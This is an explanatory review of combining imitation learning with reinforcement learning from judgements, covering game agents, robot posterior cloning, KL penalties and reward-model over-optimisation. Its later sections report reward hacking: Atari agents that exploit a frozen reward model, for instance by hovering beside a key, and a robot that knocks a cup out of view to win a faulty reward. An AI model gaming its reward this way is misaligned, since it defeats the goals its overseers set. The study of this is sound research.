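The team then trained agents with 5, 18, 71 and 165 million parameters. At every size, the agent trained with reinforcement learning beat the clone, and its performance rose with each increase in size. The researchers had not assumed that larger networks would bring such regular gains, because they had rarely done so in reinforcement learning through practice. Training on judgements again helped more with placing objects than with naming colours.

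The researchers changed the size of the clone, the reward model and the final agent together, so these runs do not show which of them needs to be large. A larger reward model might judge more accurately, or a larger policy might make better use of the same rewards. Training a small policy with a large reward model, and a large policy with a small reward model, would separate these explanations.

### Two rounds of tower building

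In the main experiment, people judged the clone's behaviour but not the behaviour that the agent learned later. The team tested a repeated version of the method on a single kind of task, building towers:

1. People asked the clone to build towers, with details of their own choosing, such as which objects to use or where to put them. This produced 55,000 episodes.
2. Raters marked the episodes, and the team trained a reward model and then an agent.
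3. People gave the same kinds of instructions to this new agent, which produced another 66,000 episodes.
4. Raters marked these too. The team trained the reward model on both sets and used it to train a second agent.

In both rounds, the reward model and the agent started from the weights of the original clone. The second agent could therefore benefit from the first only through the first agent's episodes and the marks people gave them.

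People judged each agent on recorded tower-building requests held back from training. The first agent scored higher than the clone, and the second scored higher than both the first agent and people given the same requests.

Judging the newer agent's behaviour probably helped, since raters can mark only what an agent does. But the second reward model also had more than twice as much data as the first. Collecting the extra 66,000 episodes with the original clone would have shown how much of the gain came from new behaviour and how much from extra data. The researchers say that the effect of the amount of data needs more study.

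If the tower episodes lasted the usual five minutes, the gain also took about 10,000 hours of setters' time over the two rounds, not counting the time spent marking episodes. That is a lot for one skill, though the marks might also help with related ones, such as putting a cup on a shelf. The study mentions early experiments on a question task, naming objects, but gives no scores for them.

### The comparison that is missing

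Every agent trained on judgements in the study started from the clone. The results therefore show how much judgements add to imitation, but not whether an agent needs to start from imitation to learn from judgements. An agent that started with random weights might have learned nothing, or it might have reached the same performance after more practice.

Besides providing the agent's starting weights, imitation continued during reinforcement learning and shaped both the reward model and the behaviour that people judged. An experiment that removed only the starting weights would still include this other help from imitation.

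That experiment would have taken fairly little human time. The reward model already existed, so the team could have used it to train an agent with random initial weights through setter replay, without collecting new marks. The result would show how much less practice an agent needs when it starts from the clone's weights. Measuring the saving in judgements would take much more human time, because people would have to judge an agent that starts untrained. The researchers had argued in 2020 that this would take a great deal of effort for little gain, but they did not measure it.

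Their closest evidence comes from a simpler test in the Playroom, where every instruction was to put a particular object on the bed. The agents learned from 40,498 successful human episodes, and a program counted how often they moved the right object. An agent trained with the discriminator's reward and no cloning never improved on its random starting point. An agent trained only by cloning did slightly better, apparently by putting objects on the bed at random. An agent trained with both performed reasonably well. The researchers concluded that the discriminator's reward was better at reshaping existing behaviour than at building it from nothing.

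This supports starting from imitation, but a discriminator may give almost no reward for early progress that a model of human judgement could reward. A discriminator can easily tell a person from an agent that spins on the spot, or from one that spins slightly closer to the right toy, so it may give both agents almost no reward. A human rater could mark the second as progress, and a reward model trained on such marks could reward it. The failure on the bed task therefore does not show that an untrained agent would also fail with human judgements. In the same experiment, cloning with the extra losses that link words to images did as well as, or better than, cloning with the discriminator. Better imitation can thus bring some of the gains that one might otherwise credit to reinforcement learning.

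### Who judges later agents

Researchers have since applied reinforcement learning to cloned agents in more complex games, but with less direct human judgement. Jelley and colleagues used a synthetic annotator for their agents in Bleeding Edge. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent whose rewards came first from programs and later from a language model.

SIMA 2 plays commercial games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse, and the team also trained it in the Playhouse. SIMA 2 began as Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller language models, which can also interpret images. The team trained this model to imitate recorded play. In some recordings, a setter gave instructions to a solver, as in the earlier work. In others, a person played alone and described the actions afterwards. The larger Gemini Pro model supplemented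 a small number of examples with reasoning and dialogue that fitted what was happening on the screen. The team also mixed in ordinary Gemini training data to preserve the agent's language skills.

Imitation gave the model a skill it mostly lacked. Without training on play, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the training games, and Gemini Pro at 7.0%. A language model can avoid some of this difficulty if it doesn't have to choose each key press. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* describes four agents that wrote 2,783 programs for Mineflayer, a software library for controlling a Minecraft player, and completed the game in about 27 hours.

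After imitation training, SIMA 2 practised tasks that each had a starting point, an instruction and a program to check the result. Contractors suggested most of the original tasks by exploring the games and thinking of things to do nearby. The team removed tasks that people could not finish in the time allowed. People therefore influenced what the agent practised, but programs checked whether it had succeeded. Some tasks also gave extra rewards for following instructions closely.

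It is hard to tell how much this stage added. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, the team's previous agent, but it also used a much stronger language model. The main results compare SIMA 2 before and after reinforcement learning only on abilities other than game play, where the effects were mixed. After imitation, the agent scored 25.5% below the original Gemini model on a mathematics test, and reinforcement learning reduced the gap to 15.4%. On a coding test, the gap grew from 4.0% to 8.4%.

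In a later experiment, the team put SIMA 2 into ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not trained on. Gemini watched a video of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team instructed Gemini to consider whether the agent completed the task and whether it took unnecessary actions, and adjusted these instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of attempts. This is the closest SIMA 2's rewards came to human judgement. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts, with no human demonstrations of ASKA.

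At first, SIMA 2 succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. Imitation in other games had already given it some successes to build on. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average was higher than that of people who had played the game for hours. But both the rewards and the final scores came from Gemini, so some of the increase could come from behaviour that Gemini scores too highly.

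The result of a separate test is harder to explain that way. The team let Gemini choose tasks that would help the agent advance in ASKA, trained the agent on them, and then gave it instructions by hand. The agent got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

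## When is an imitating policy a poor place to start?

The Playhouse agents and SIMA 2 improved on the clones they started from. Some clones are much harder to improve, and their success rates do not show which ones. In the console game Bleeding Edge, Jelley and colleagues trained one clone to reach two jump pads that looked equally easy. The agent learned to reach the left pad consistently, but its progress towards the right pad stalled.

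### The right-hand jump pad

The task is again to run across an island to one of three jump pads. Players start at one of four points, and an efficient player takes about ten seconds. The agent receives only the screen image and uses the same buttons and joysticks as a human player. An agent acting at random never reaches a pad. After cloning 9,875 hours of human play, the agent reached a pad in 56% of 1,000 attempts and favoured the middle one, as people do.

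Jelley and colleagues attribute the failures largely to differences between the recordings and the test. For example, the recordings feature thirteen characters, but the test used only one, Ninja. The researchers therefore chose 300 successful Ninja runs, 100 to each pad, and continued cloning on those. The agent then reached a pad in 89% of attempts and divided its runs more evenly among the three.

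The 9,875 hours of general recordings still helped. An agent that learned from the 300 runs alone failed in about 20% of attempts, roughly twice as often as the agent with the broader training. When it missed a pad, it kept running into the wall behind. The agent with the broader training sometimes turned round and tried again. It had presumably learned this from the general recordings, since none of the 300 runs showed such a recovery.

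In the last stage, the researchers picked one pad as the goal. The reward model, trained on the synthetic annotator's rankings, gave each attempt a single score. Reinforcement learning then made all the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Training changed only the last layers of the network and took 9,600 attempts, or about a day of play.

The agent learned to reach the left pad consistently when that was its goal, but when the goal was the right pad, it succeeded only about 40% of the time after the same amount of training. The clone's attempts explain the difference. Its successful runs to the left pad were spread fairly evenly across all four starting points, but only 1% of its successful runs to the right pad began on the right-hand side of the island. Half of all attempts begin there, so the agent almost never earned a high reward in half of its practice. An agent that always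 reached the right pad from the left-hand starts and never from the others would succeed 50% of the time, so a plateau near 40% is not surprising.

To check this explanation, the researchers went back to the first clone, whose runs were more varied. It improved at more similar rates towards the two pads, but more slowly, and its final success rate was lower than the second clone's on the left pad. The comparison is slightly unfair to the first clone, because the reward models were trained on the second clone's attempts and may have scored the first clone's runs less accurately. In another test, with noisier results, the agent cloned from the 300 runs alone made better progress towards the right pad than the agent with the broader training, although it failed more often at the start.

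### Cloning the best attempts first

The researchers fixed the problem by adding a stage they call preference fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They used the reward model to score the 1,000 attempts it had learned from, then trained the agent to imitate the top-scoring 20%. With this start, the agent learned to reach the right pad reliably with the same amount of practice. The extra stage also sped up training towards the left pad. It needs no new judgements, because it reuses the existing reward model and attempts.

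Why this worked is unclear, since very few of the best attempts can have come from the right-hand starts. If about 300 of the 1,000 attempts reached the right pad, around three of them began on the right. The agent may have learned a general tendency to head for the right pad and carried it over to the right-hand starts, which would have given reinforcement learning some successes to strengthen there. If so, the remedy depends on how well the network generalises, and it might fail where the missing behaviour has little in common with what the agent already does.

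All the preferences were synthetic, so the study does not show how many human judgements the method would need. Human judges would still face the same gap in the clone's behaviour.

### Why cloning rules out unseen actions

In Bleeding Edge the clone seldom took the right route from certain starts. In tabular problems, where a clone copies the recorded frequencies, cloning can remove an action entirely. If a demonstrator takes some action one time in five, and the recordings contain three visits to the state, the chance that the action never appears is 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or 51%. When it doesn't appear, the clone gives it a probability of zero, and practice with the clone will never produce it. A neural network rarely gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but a probability close to zero has much the same effect.

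Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this can make a clone impossible to improve by practice. For any small ε, they construct two tasks and a demonstrator. If the clone is trained on fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations, then with probability at least one half, every policy that uses only the clone's actions earns over ε less reward than the demonstrator. In at least one of the two tasks, a learner that has only the clone's attempts to learn from will, on average, end up at least half a point of reward below the best policy, however many attempts it has. The result matters most when demonstrations are scarce, since for ε = 0.01 the threshold is only five.

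Making the clone act at random now and then gives every action some probability, but it also adds mistakes in states where the clone was already right. Suppose the clone makes every choice correctly in the earlier task of 20 choices between two options. If it instead acts at random 10% of the time, it chooses wrongly 5% of the time and completes only 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%, of its attempts.

Wagenmaker and colleagues show that the amount of noise must therefore be very small if the clone is to keep its performance guarantee. In some tasks, coverage, measured by the factor γ defined earlier, can then be at most

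$$\gamma \le \frac{64}{A}\cdot\frac{H^2 S\log T}{T},$$

where *H* is the number of steps in an episode, *S* the number of states, *A* the number of actions and *T* the number of demonstrations. As *T* grows, the clone's guarantee becomes stricter and leaves less room for noise. A clone trained on many demonstrations may then need an enormous number of attempts to find an action that is still missing in some rarely visited state.

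### Estimating what the demonstrator might have done

Wagenmaker and colleagues' method, posterior behavioural cloning, adds variety only where the recordings leave the demonstrator's behaviour uncertain. It uses Bayesian inference, which starts by giving every possible set of action probabilities equal weight, adjusts the weights with each recorded action, and then averages the sets by weight.

Suppose there are two actions, and *p* is the unknown probability that the demonstrator takes the first one. At the outset, all values of *p* between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The recordings then show three visits to the state, with the first action each time. A demonstrator with a given *p* would do this with probability *p*<sup>3</sup>, so the updated density is proportional to *p*<sup>3</sup>. It must integrate to 1, which makes it 4*p*<sup>3</sup>, and the average value of *p* is

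$$\int_0^1 p\cdot 4p^3\,dp = \frac{4}{5}.$$

The posterior estimate therefore gives the second action a probability of 1/5, while standard cloning gives it 0. For *A* actions the same calculation leads to

$$\pi_{\text{post}}(a\mid s)=\frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+A},$$

where *n*(*s*) is the number of recorded visits to state *s* and *n*(*s*,*a*) is the number of those visits in which the demonstrator took action *a*. With 300 visits instead of three, and still only the first action, the second gets 1/302, or about 0.3%. The extra variety fades as the evidence builds up.

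Always acting on the posterior estimate would still cause too many mistakes, so the method mixes it with the ordinary clone:

$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{clone}}+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{post}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{\max\{A,\,H,\,\log(HT)\}}.$$

With two actions and 20-step episodes, α is 1/20 unless there are millions of demonstrations. Without a small correction that the proof requires, the unseen action then has a probability of 1/20 × 1/5 = 1/100, so the agent will try it about once in a hundred visits.

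Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this mixture has a performance bound of the same order as standard cloning. Ignoring logarithmic factors, finding one of the demonstrator's less common actions takes at most about *A* + *H* times as many samples from the mixture as from the demonstrator. They also prove that no method with the same performance guarantee can reduce this factor much below *A*. The mixture is therefore close to the best possible when episodes have no more steps than there are actions. For long episodes with few actions, these results don't rule out a better method.

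The variety does little harm because it occurs mostly in states where the clone's choice of action was already uncertain. However, the method makes unseen actions available without identifying which are good, so the agent has to learn that later from a reward.

### From counts to robots

A robot's movements are continuous and its camera almost never records the same image twice, so there are almost no exact repeats to count. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train an ensemble of networks to predict the demonstrator's action, each on a different random sample of the recordings. The networks' predictions agree where recordings are plentiful and differ where they are sparse.

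The researchers then train a single policy as usual, but add random noise to each recorded action in proportion to the ensemble's disagreement at that moment. In a simplified model where the demonstrator's actions follow a normal distribution with variance 1, the correct noise has a variance of 1/(1 + *n*) after *n* observations, which is 1/4 after three observations and 1/100 after 99. For real recordings, the ensemble only approximates the correct noise.

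*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) provides some support for using several networks. Actions sampled from one pretrained policy clustered tightly, while the pooled actions of three policies trained separately on identical data spread more widely. A single imitating policy can therefore produce a much narrower range of actions than the data require.

The main experiments used two robot simulators. In Robomimic, each policy learned one task from human demonstrations. In Libero, one policy learned 16 kitchen tasks from images and written instructions. The reward was always 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the results are about practice and don't show whether the method reduces the need for human judgements.

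The table shows the results of a simple form of improvement. The starting policy made 1,000 attempts, and a second network learned from them to estimate the value of each action. From then on, the policy proposed several actions at each step and the robot took the one with the highest estimate. The comparison policies in the third column learned from actions with the same amount of noise everywhere.

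| Task | Standard cloning | Cloning with uniform noise | Posterior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic Lift | 71.0% → 59.4% | 68.0% → 61.5% | 69.7% → 74.2% |
| Robomimic Can | 43.1% → 70.3% | 42.3% → 77.9% | 44.7% → 75.0% |
| Robomimic Square | 17.9% → 44.8% | 17.8% → 48.1% | 18.1% → 52.4% |
| Libero, 16 tasks | 22.2% → 33.1% | 20.9% → 43.1% | 23.5% → 55.1% |

The three kinds of policy began with similar success rates, but in Libero their final rates differed widely. With 2,000 attempts, posterior cloning reached 63.4% and standard cloning 36.3%. On Lift, choosing among the standard clone's actions lowered its success rate, which recovered only to 68.1% with 2,000 attempts.

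Uniform noise did better than one might expect from the theory. After 1,000 attempts it beat standard cloning on every row of the table, and it also beat posterior cloning on the Can task, by 77.9% to 75.0%. That lead could be chance, since the standard errors are 1.2 and 2.5 percentage points. After 2,000 attempts, posterior cloning was ahead by 84.5% to 82.4%. Still, uniform noise is a reasonable first thing to try if an ensemble is too much trouble.

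The researchers also used two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DSRL and DPPO. DSRL keeps the clone's weights fixed and learns which random inputs to feed it. On Lift and Can, it needed about half as many samples to reach 75% success when it started from posterior cloning. DPPO changes the weights, and the reduction in samples on Square was similar.

On a real robot arm, the policies learned from ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 practice attempts, the standard clone had improved from 3 successes in 20 trials to 5, and the posterior clone from 7 to 13. On a banana pick-up task, the standard clone improved from 2 to 10 and the posterior clone from 4 to 16. These are rough estimates because each figure comes from only 20 trials, and the posterior clone had some of its final lead before practice.

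In a further test on Lift, Wagenmaker and colleagues used one policy to collect the 2,000 practice attempts and another to propose actions afterwards. When the standard clone practised and the posterior clone proposed the actions, success was 82.7%, about the same as when the posterior clone did both (81.3%). When the two swapped roles, success fell to 29.4%. So posterior cloning helped by giving a wider choice of actions at the end, and probably not by helping the robot discover more during practice. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one policy does both jobs, so the two effects are hard to separate.

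### Reliable from some starts, hopeless from others

A single success rate hides how the successes are distributed, as the right-hand jump pad showed. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, measure this by letting a policy try several times from the same starting position. If *q<sub>c</sub>* is its chance of success from start *c*, the proportion of starts from which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is, on average,

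$$P_k=\mathbb{E}_c\big[1-(1-q_c)^k\big].$$

Suppose a cup is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a table. One robot succeeds half the time on each side, while another always succeeds on the left and never on the right. Both succeed on 50% of first attempts. If they get ten attempts at each cup position, the first robot succeeds at least once in 99.9% of cases, while the second still succeeds in only 50%. The first is the better candidate for further training because a reward can strengthen successes on both sides.

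Sun and colleagues found that ordinary cloning gradually makes robots succeed more consistently from some starts and fail more consistently from others. They cloned policies for simulated tasks from 200 demonstrations each and tested them at many points during training. Success on the first attempt kept rising or levelled off, while success within many attempts peaked earlier and then fell. In a threading task, they made 32 attempts from each of 500 starts. Late in training, the share of starts with many successes grew, but so did the share with none.

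The cause appears to be overfitting to the demonstrations. The researchers trained two policies for the threading task on separate sets of 200 demonstrations and compared the actions they proposed for new images. These actions became more similar at first, but later grew less similar again, and each policy produced actions increasingly close to those in its own demonstrations.

To test whether this matters for later training, Sun and colleagues compared the final version of each clone with an earlier version that had similar first-attempt success but succeeded from more starting states. They collected the same number of attempts from each, added the successful ones to the demonstrations and trained new clones. In the threading task, the new clone succeeded on 37.1% of first attempts with extra data from the earlier version and 32.1% with data from the final one. In a task that involved putting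 away a mug, the figures were 55.8% and 50.2%. The earlier version was also the better start for reinforcement learning. This held in four of five tasks even with an algorithm that could change the whole policy. As in the posterior-cloning experiments, the training signal was task success and involved no human preferences.

Stopping much earlier produced a clone with more variety but a lower success rate, and it learned slowly at first. With enough practice, it overtook the other versions on some tasks but not on all of them. Success within many attempts is therefore useful mainly for choosing between clones that do about equally well on the first attempt. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of variety, since an overfitted clone may differ from an earlier version in other ways.

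Training a clone for longer does not always make it more reliable. On a real robot that had to push a T-shaped block into place, the version trained for 46 passes through the data succeeded more often than the version trained for 200, by 10 percentage points on first attempts and by 20 points within five attempts. The extra training seems to have made the clone worse here, though the test covered only 20 starting positions.

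Measuring success within many attempts is impractical on most real robots, because somebody must return everything to the same position each time. Sun and colleagues chose their earlier versions using only recordings. For each recorded situation held back from training, they sampled many actions from the clone and compared them with the demonstrator's. The closest samples had their smallest errors early in training, while the errors of the worse samples kept shrinking for longer. They chose the version that best balanced the two kinds of error.

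They also found a way to avoid the trade-off. They trained a separate network to generate new pairs of images and actions, and mixed these equally with the real recordings. Clones trained on this mix kept their variety late in training, and succeeded on the first attempt as often as ordinary clones, sometimes more often.

### Tests of posterior cloning by other researchers

In tests by Sun and colleagues, posterior cloning preserved success within ten attempts better than standard cloning did, as its designers would expect. However, it lowered first-attempt success on some tasks, a drop that did not appear in the original experiments. A likely reason is that the method changes the recorded action but not the image, so some altered actions no longer suit what the image shows.

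Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TMRL*, report a less favourable result on tasks outside the demonstrations. In one, a simulated arm had to move a cube from starting positions absent from the recordings. Neither standard nor posterior cloning succeeded even once, however many attempts were allowed from each start. After reinforcement learning with a reward for the task, posterior cloning did about as well as standard cloning, which had almost no success with the cube. Posterior cloning adds its noise only at recorded observations, so the policy's behaviour elsewhere depends on how the network generalises.

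Hong and colleagues also object that posterior cloning adds independent noise at each step, which tends to make a robot dither when it may need to follow a different course altogether. They add noise to the policy's inputs instead. This makes similar situations harder for the policy to distinguish, so it uses whole sequences of movements from related situations. With enough noise, the input carries no information, and the policy draws on everything in the recordings. During reinforcement learning, the agent also learns how much noise to apply at each moment.

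This suits a robot that has useful skills but does the wrong task. When asked to put a sausage in a pot, one pretrained policy reached for a carrot almost every time. The trained agent applied a lot of noise at first, which let it reach for the sausage, and less once it held the sausage, because the original policy could already place objects in the pot. On this and two other real tasks, the method reached nearly perfect success in under an hour of practice. DSRL, which can only choose among the original policy's actions, learned none of the three. Hong and colleagues tested posterior cloning only in simulation, and their comparison favours a method of their own, but the cube task shows that covering a demonstrator's actions in familiar situations may be of little use elsewhere.

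### Which kind of variety helps

In *From Prior to Pro*, Sun and Song (2026) look at the variety among a clone's good actions separately from the variety among its bad ones. Their method keeps the clone fixed and trains a second network to make small corrections to its movements. On Tool Hang, a simulated assembly task with 50 demonstrations, this raised the success rate from 45% to over 90% in roughly 2,000 attempts.

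To see which clones are easiest to improve, Sun and Song sample several actions from the clone at each moment of the demonstrations. They count an action as good if a trained value network predicts it will lead to a result close to the demonstrator's. They then measure the share of good actions and how widely the bad actions are spread.

As cloning continued, the clones proposed fewer good actions, but their failures also became more alike. The best final agents came from clones in the middle of training, which still proposed many good actions and whose failures were already somewhat less varied. A small correction can fix a mistake that recurs in the same form, such as stopping slightly short of a hook, but twenty different mistakes are much harder to correct.

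The choice of demonstrations had a similar effect. On a task called Transport, Sun and Song compared a policy cloned from recordings of a mixed group of people with one cloned from recordings of proficient operators only. The mixed-group clone proposed good actions more often and had a higher initial success rate, but its bad actions were much more varied, and it did worse after reinforcement learning. Increasing the number of demonstrations, by contrast, made later learning faster.

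These are correlations across a few tasks, and the measures depend on the value network's estimates. Still, they suggest a limit to methods that widen the clone's behaviour without distinguishing good actions from bad, since such methods are likely to add both kinds of variety. The correlations may also explain why much earlier versions of a clone sometimes learn slowly despite succeeding from more starts.

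In Sun and Song's experiments with a real robot, a person watched each attempt and entered a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The robot learned to insert a gear, screw in a light bulb and thread a belt around two pulleys. These experiments are closer to learning from human judgements than the simulated tests are, but they used no reward model, and a near miss scored the same as any other failure. A judge who could reward partial progress might improve a narrow clone more, provided that the clone sometimes made such progress.

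Weak demonstrators raise a separate problem, because a clone may cover everything they do and still lack the actions needed to do better. The recordings from Bleeding Edge included novices and deliberately disruptive players, and selecting 300 good runs reduced their influence but also reduced variety. Weak demonstrations probably do more harm the longer the agent has to imitate them. A clone of a mediocre player can be a good start if it reaches useful situations and later training can replace its habits. In the Atari game Enduro, imitating a weak player held the agents back, but those agents kept the imitation loss throughout reinforcement learning, so the result does not show that they would have done badly if they had only started from the weak player's clone.

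## What keeps the trained agent close to human behaviour, and is that good?

Continuing to imitate a demonstrator during reinforcement learning helps in some tasks and hurts in others. When Ibarz and colleagues phased out the imitation loss, their Atari agents got worse at Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye but better at Enduro, where the demonstrator was weak.

The imitation loss is one of several restraints that keep an agent near the human behaviour it started from. Others are a KL penalty, demonstrations kept permanently in the training data, and limits on which of the network's weights can change. Researchers use them because reinforcement learning can destroy skills the agent learned by imitation. It can also produce behaviour that the reward model scores highly but that people would not want.

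### Forgetting useful skills

A policy network uses the same weights for many skills, so when reinforcement learning adjusts them to make a robot reach for a cup faster, it may also change how the robot lets go of one. This doesn't affect the reward until the robot has to put a cup down, and by then it may have forgotten how to do so the way it learned by imitation. Baker and colleagues suspected that this kind of forgetting was why their Minecraft agents stopped improving when trained without a KL penalty.

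Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, tested several restraints separately. Their agent learned to control the thrusters of a simulated lunar lander from human demonstrations and a reward from the simulator. In their full method, the agent trains on the demonstrations before it practises, and a quarter of every later training batch still comes from them. The imitation loss applies throughout, alongside the reinforcement-learning losses. The table shows each version's average reward during training, over three runs.

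| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Cloning alone | −49 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 153 |
| Cloning, then ordinary reinforcement learning | −57 |
| Full method without the imitation loss | −106 |
| Full method without the initial training | 253 |
| Full method | 262 |

The agent without the imitation loss did well for the first few hundred thousand steps, then got steadily worse, with several sudden collapses. Keeping the demonstrations in its training data was not enough to prevent this. The experiment used no reward model, so a faulty one cannot explain the decline.

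However, the learning algorithm was unstable even without demonstrations, losing much of its performance after about four million steps. The imitation loss may therefore have helped as much by steadying the algorithm as by preserving human skills. Skipping the initial training made the agent worse at first but hardly lowered its average, so continued imitation mattered more here than the initial training. The initial training would probably matter more in a task with rarer rewards, since this lander received a reward at every step.

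### Exploiting the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested what happens when people stop judging. They took the reward model from their best run of each Atari game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. No new agent did significantly better than the originals, even though a fixed reward model should have been easier to learn from than a changing one. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. During training in these three games, the predicted reward rose while the true score fell sharply. The agents had found loopholes, such as repeating behaviour that earned predicted reward but no points.

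The labels in this experiment came from a synthetic annotator that knew the true score, so human error was not the cause. A more likely cause is that the reward model was trained only on the first agent's clips. The new agent could behave in ways the labels did not cover, where the model's predictions were unreliable. Timing errors also helped to create loopholes. The reward model was less accurate over a second or two than over longer stretches, so it might, for example, give some reward just before the character reached a key. An agent could then learn to hover beside the key instead of taking it.

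In the normal procedure, the annotator keeps labelling new clips, so a loophole appears in the clips once the agent starts using it often. The annotator marks those clips down, and the reward model learns to give them less reward. The correction also applies to old attempts, because the current reward model recalculates the reward for each stored step whenever training uses it. In some runs the agent's score still dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward model.

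Fresh labels thus limit the exploitation of loopholes without tying the agent to human behaviour. But people must keep providing labels throughout training, and the labels correct a loophole only after the agent has begun to use it. That delay may be acceptable in an Atari game, but less so for a robot in a kitchen.

### What a KL penalty does

A KL penalty works without new labels. It compares the current policy π with a reference policy π₀, usually the clone, and makes unusual actions costly. For a single choice among actions *a* with rewards *r*(*a*), training maximises

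$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)\;-\;\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The second sum is the KL divergence. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π gives more probability to actions that were rare under π₀. The weight β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

To find the best policy, write the reward as *r*(*a*) = β ln *e*<sup>*r*(*a*)/β</sup> and move it inside the logarithm:

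$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}.$$

The terms in the denominator do not generally add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, *Z*, turns them into a policy:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

The objective is then β ln *Z* minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. Since *Z* does not depend on π and a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is highest when π equals π\*. The best policy therefore multiplies each of the clone's probabilities by *e*<sup>*r*(*a*)/β</sup> and rescales the results to add up to 1.

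Suppose a cloned robot grasps a cup by the rim 90% of the time and by the handle 10% of the time. The reward is 0 for the rim and 1 for the handle. With β = 0.5, the handle's weight is 0.1 × *e*² ≈ 0.74 and the rim's is 0.9, so the trained robot uses the handle about 45% of the time. With β = 0.1, the handle's weight is about 2,200, and the robot uses it more than 99% of the time. If the clone never used the handle, the handle's weight would be zero for every β. Training with a KL penalty therefore cannot add an action that the clone never takes.

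Now suppose there is a third action, knocking the cup out of the camera's view. The clone does this once in a thousand attempts, and a faulty reward model gives it a reward of 2. With β = 0.5, the best policy under the penalty does it about 3% of the time and uses the handle about 44% of the time. The weaker penalty, β = 0.1, helped when the rewards were right, but here it leads the robot to knock the cup out of view in over 99% of attempts.

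The stronger penalty helps only because people rarely knock the cup away. If the third action were an excellent grip that people rarely use, and it deserved its reward of 2, the penalty would hold it to the same 3%, because the calculation doesn't take into account whether a reward is deserved.

### The restraints in the game agents

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researchers kept the imitation loss and also tried a KL penalty towards the original clone. Only the part of the policy that decides when to speak needed the penalty, and a weight of 0.001 was enough. The researchers do not explain why, but it is possibly because people speak only occasionally, so even a small increase in the chance of speaking at each moment could lead to constant chatter.

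An imitation loss, unlike a KL penalty, applies only to situations in the human recordings. It rises when the agent gives less probability to what the person did there. If the agent drops a cup behind the sofa, where no demonstrator ever dropped one, the imitation loss affects its next action only through what the network has learned from other situations. A KL penalty still applies there, because it compares the agent with the clone wherever the agent goes, but the clone may have no sensible behaviour to preserve. A KL penalty can also preserve the clone's mistakes, whereas an imitation loss pulls the agent towards what people did.

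The Atari agents had an imitation loss and kept the demonstrations permanently in their memory, called the replay buffer. Each buffer also held up to a million steps of the agent's own play, with new steps replacing the oldest. In Montezuma's Revenge, the demonstrations made up less than 2% of a full buffer, but Ibarz and colleagues gave them a bonus that made training use them more often.

Demonstrations in the buffer restrain the agent, but the reinforcement-learning loss also trains on them, so the agent can learn that a distant room is valuable before it gets there. For this to work, the agent has to train on them often enough. When Goecks and colleagues gave the lander its reward only at the end of each episode, the agent with a fixed quarter of demonstrations in every batch kept improving. Another version, which chose stored steps according to how badly the agent had predicted their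 value, broke down after about 1.3 million steps.

In Bleeding Edge, Jelley and colleagues tried a KL penalty and found it unnecessary. They think this is because they trained only the network's last layer, which left the clone's way of interpreting the screen intact. Training only the last layer restricts what the agent can learn, but it does not limit the KL divergence. The last layer can still make a rare action very common, and the agent went from spreading its runs over three jump pads to heading consistently for one.

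Their reward model was frozen too, yet the agent's true success rate kept rising. The result may differ from Atari because this agent trained for far fewer steps. At ten steps a second, its day of play comes to under 900,000 steps, less than a fiftieth of the Atari agents' total. The goal was also simple, and the annotator had ranked whole attempts instead of short clips, which left fewer timing errors to exploit. Training all the layers for longer on the same reward model would show how much restricting training to the last layer had protected the agent.

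### How much training a reward model can take

The best-known measurements of exploitation come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judge with one large reward model, which they called the gold model, because they needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models. They then trained a policy on a smaller model's scores and checked the policy's responses with the gold model.

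As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose at first and later fell, a pattern they call over-optimisation. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, their results fit the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model and its training data. The slope is *a* − *b* − *b* ln *d*, so the score peaks when ln *d* = *a*/*b* − 1. If *a* is three times *b*, for example, the peak is at *d* ≈ 7.4, and by *d* ≈ 20 the policy is no better than when it started.

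Random errors in the reward model would not cause this fall in the true score by themselves. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response predicted to be 2 points above average would then have an expected true reward only 1 point above average, but choosing higher-scoring responses would still get better ones on average. For the true score to fall, the errors must be larger or more frequent where training takes the policy, as they seem to have been in the frozen Atari games.

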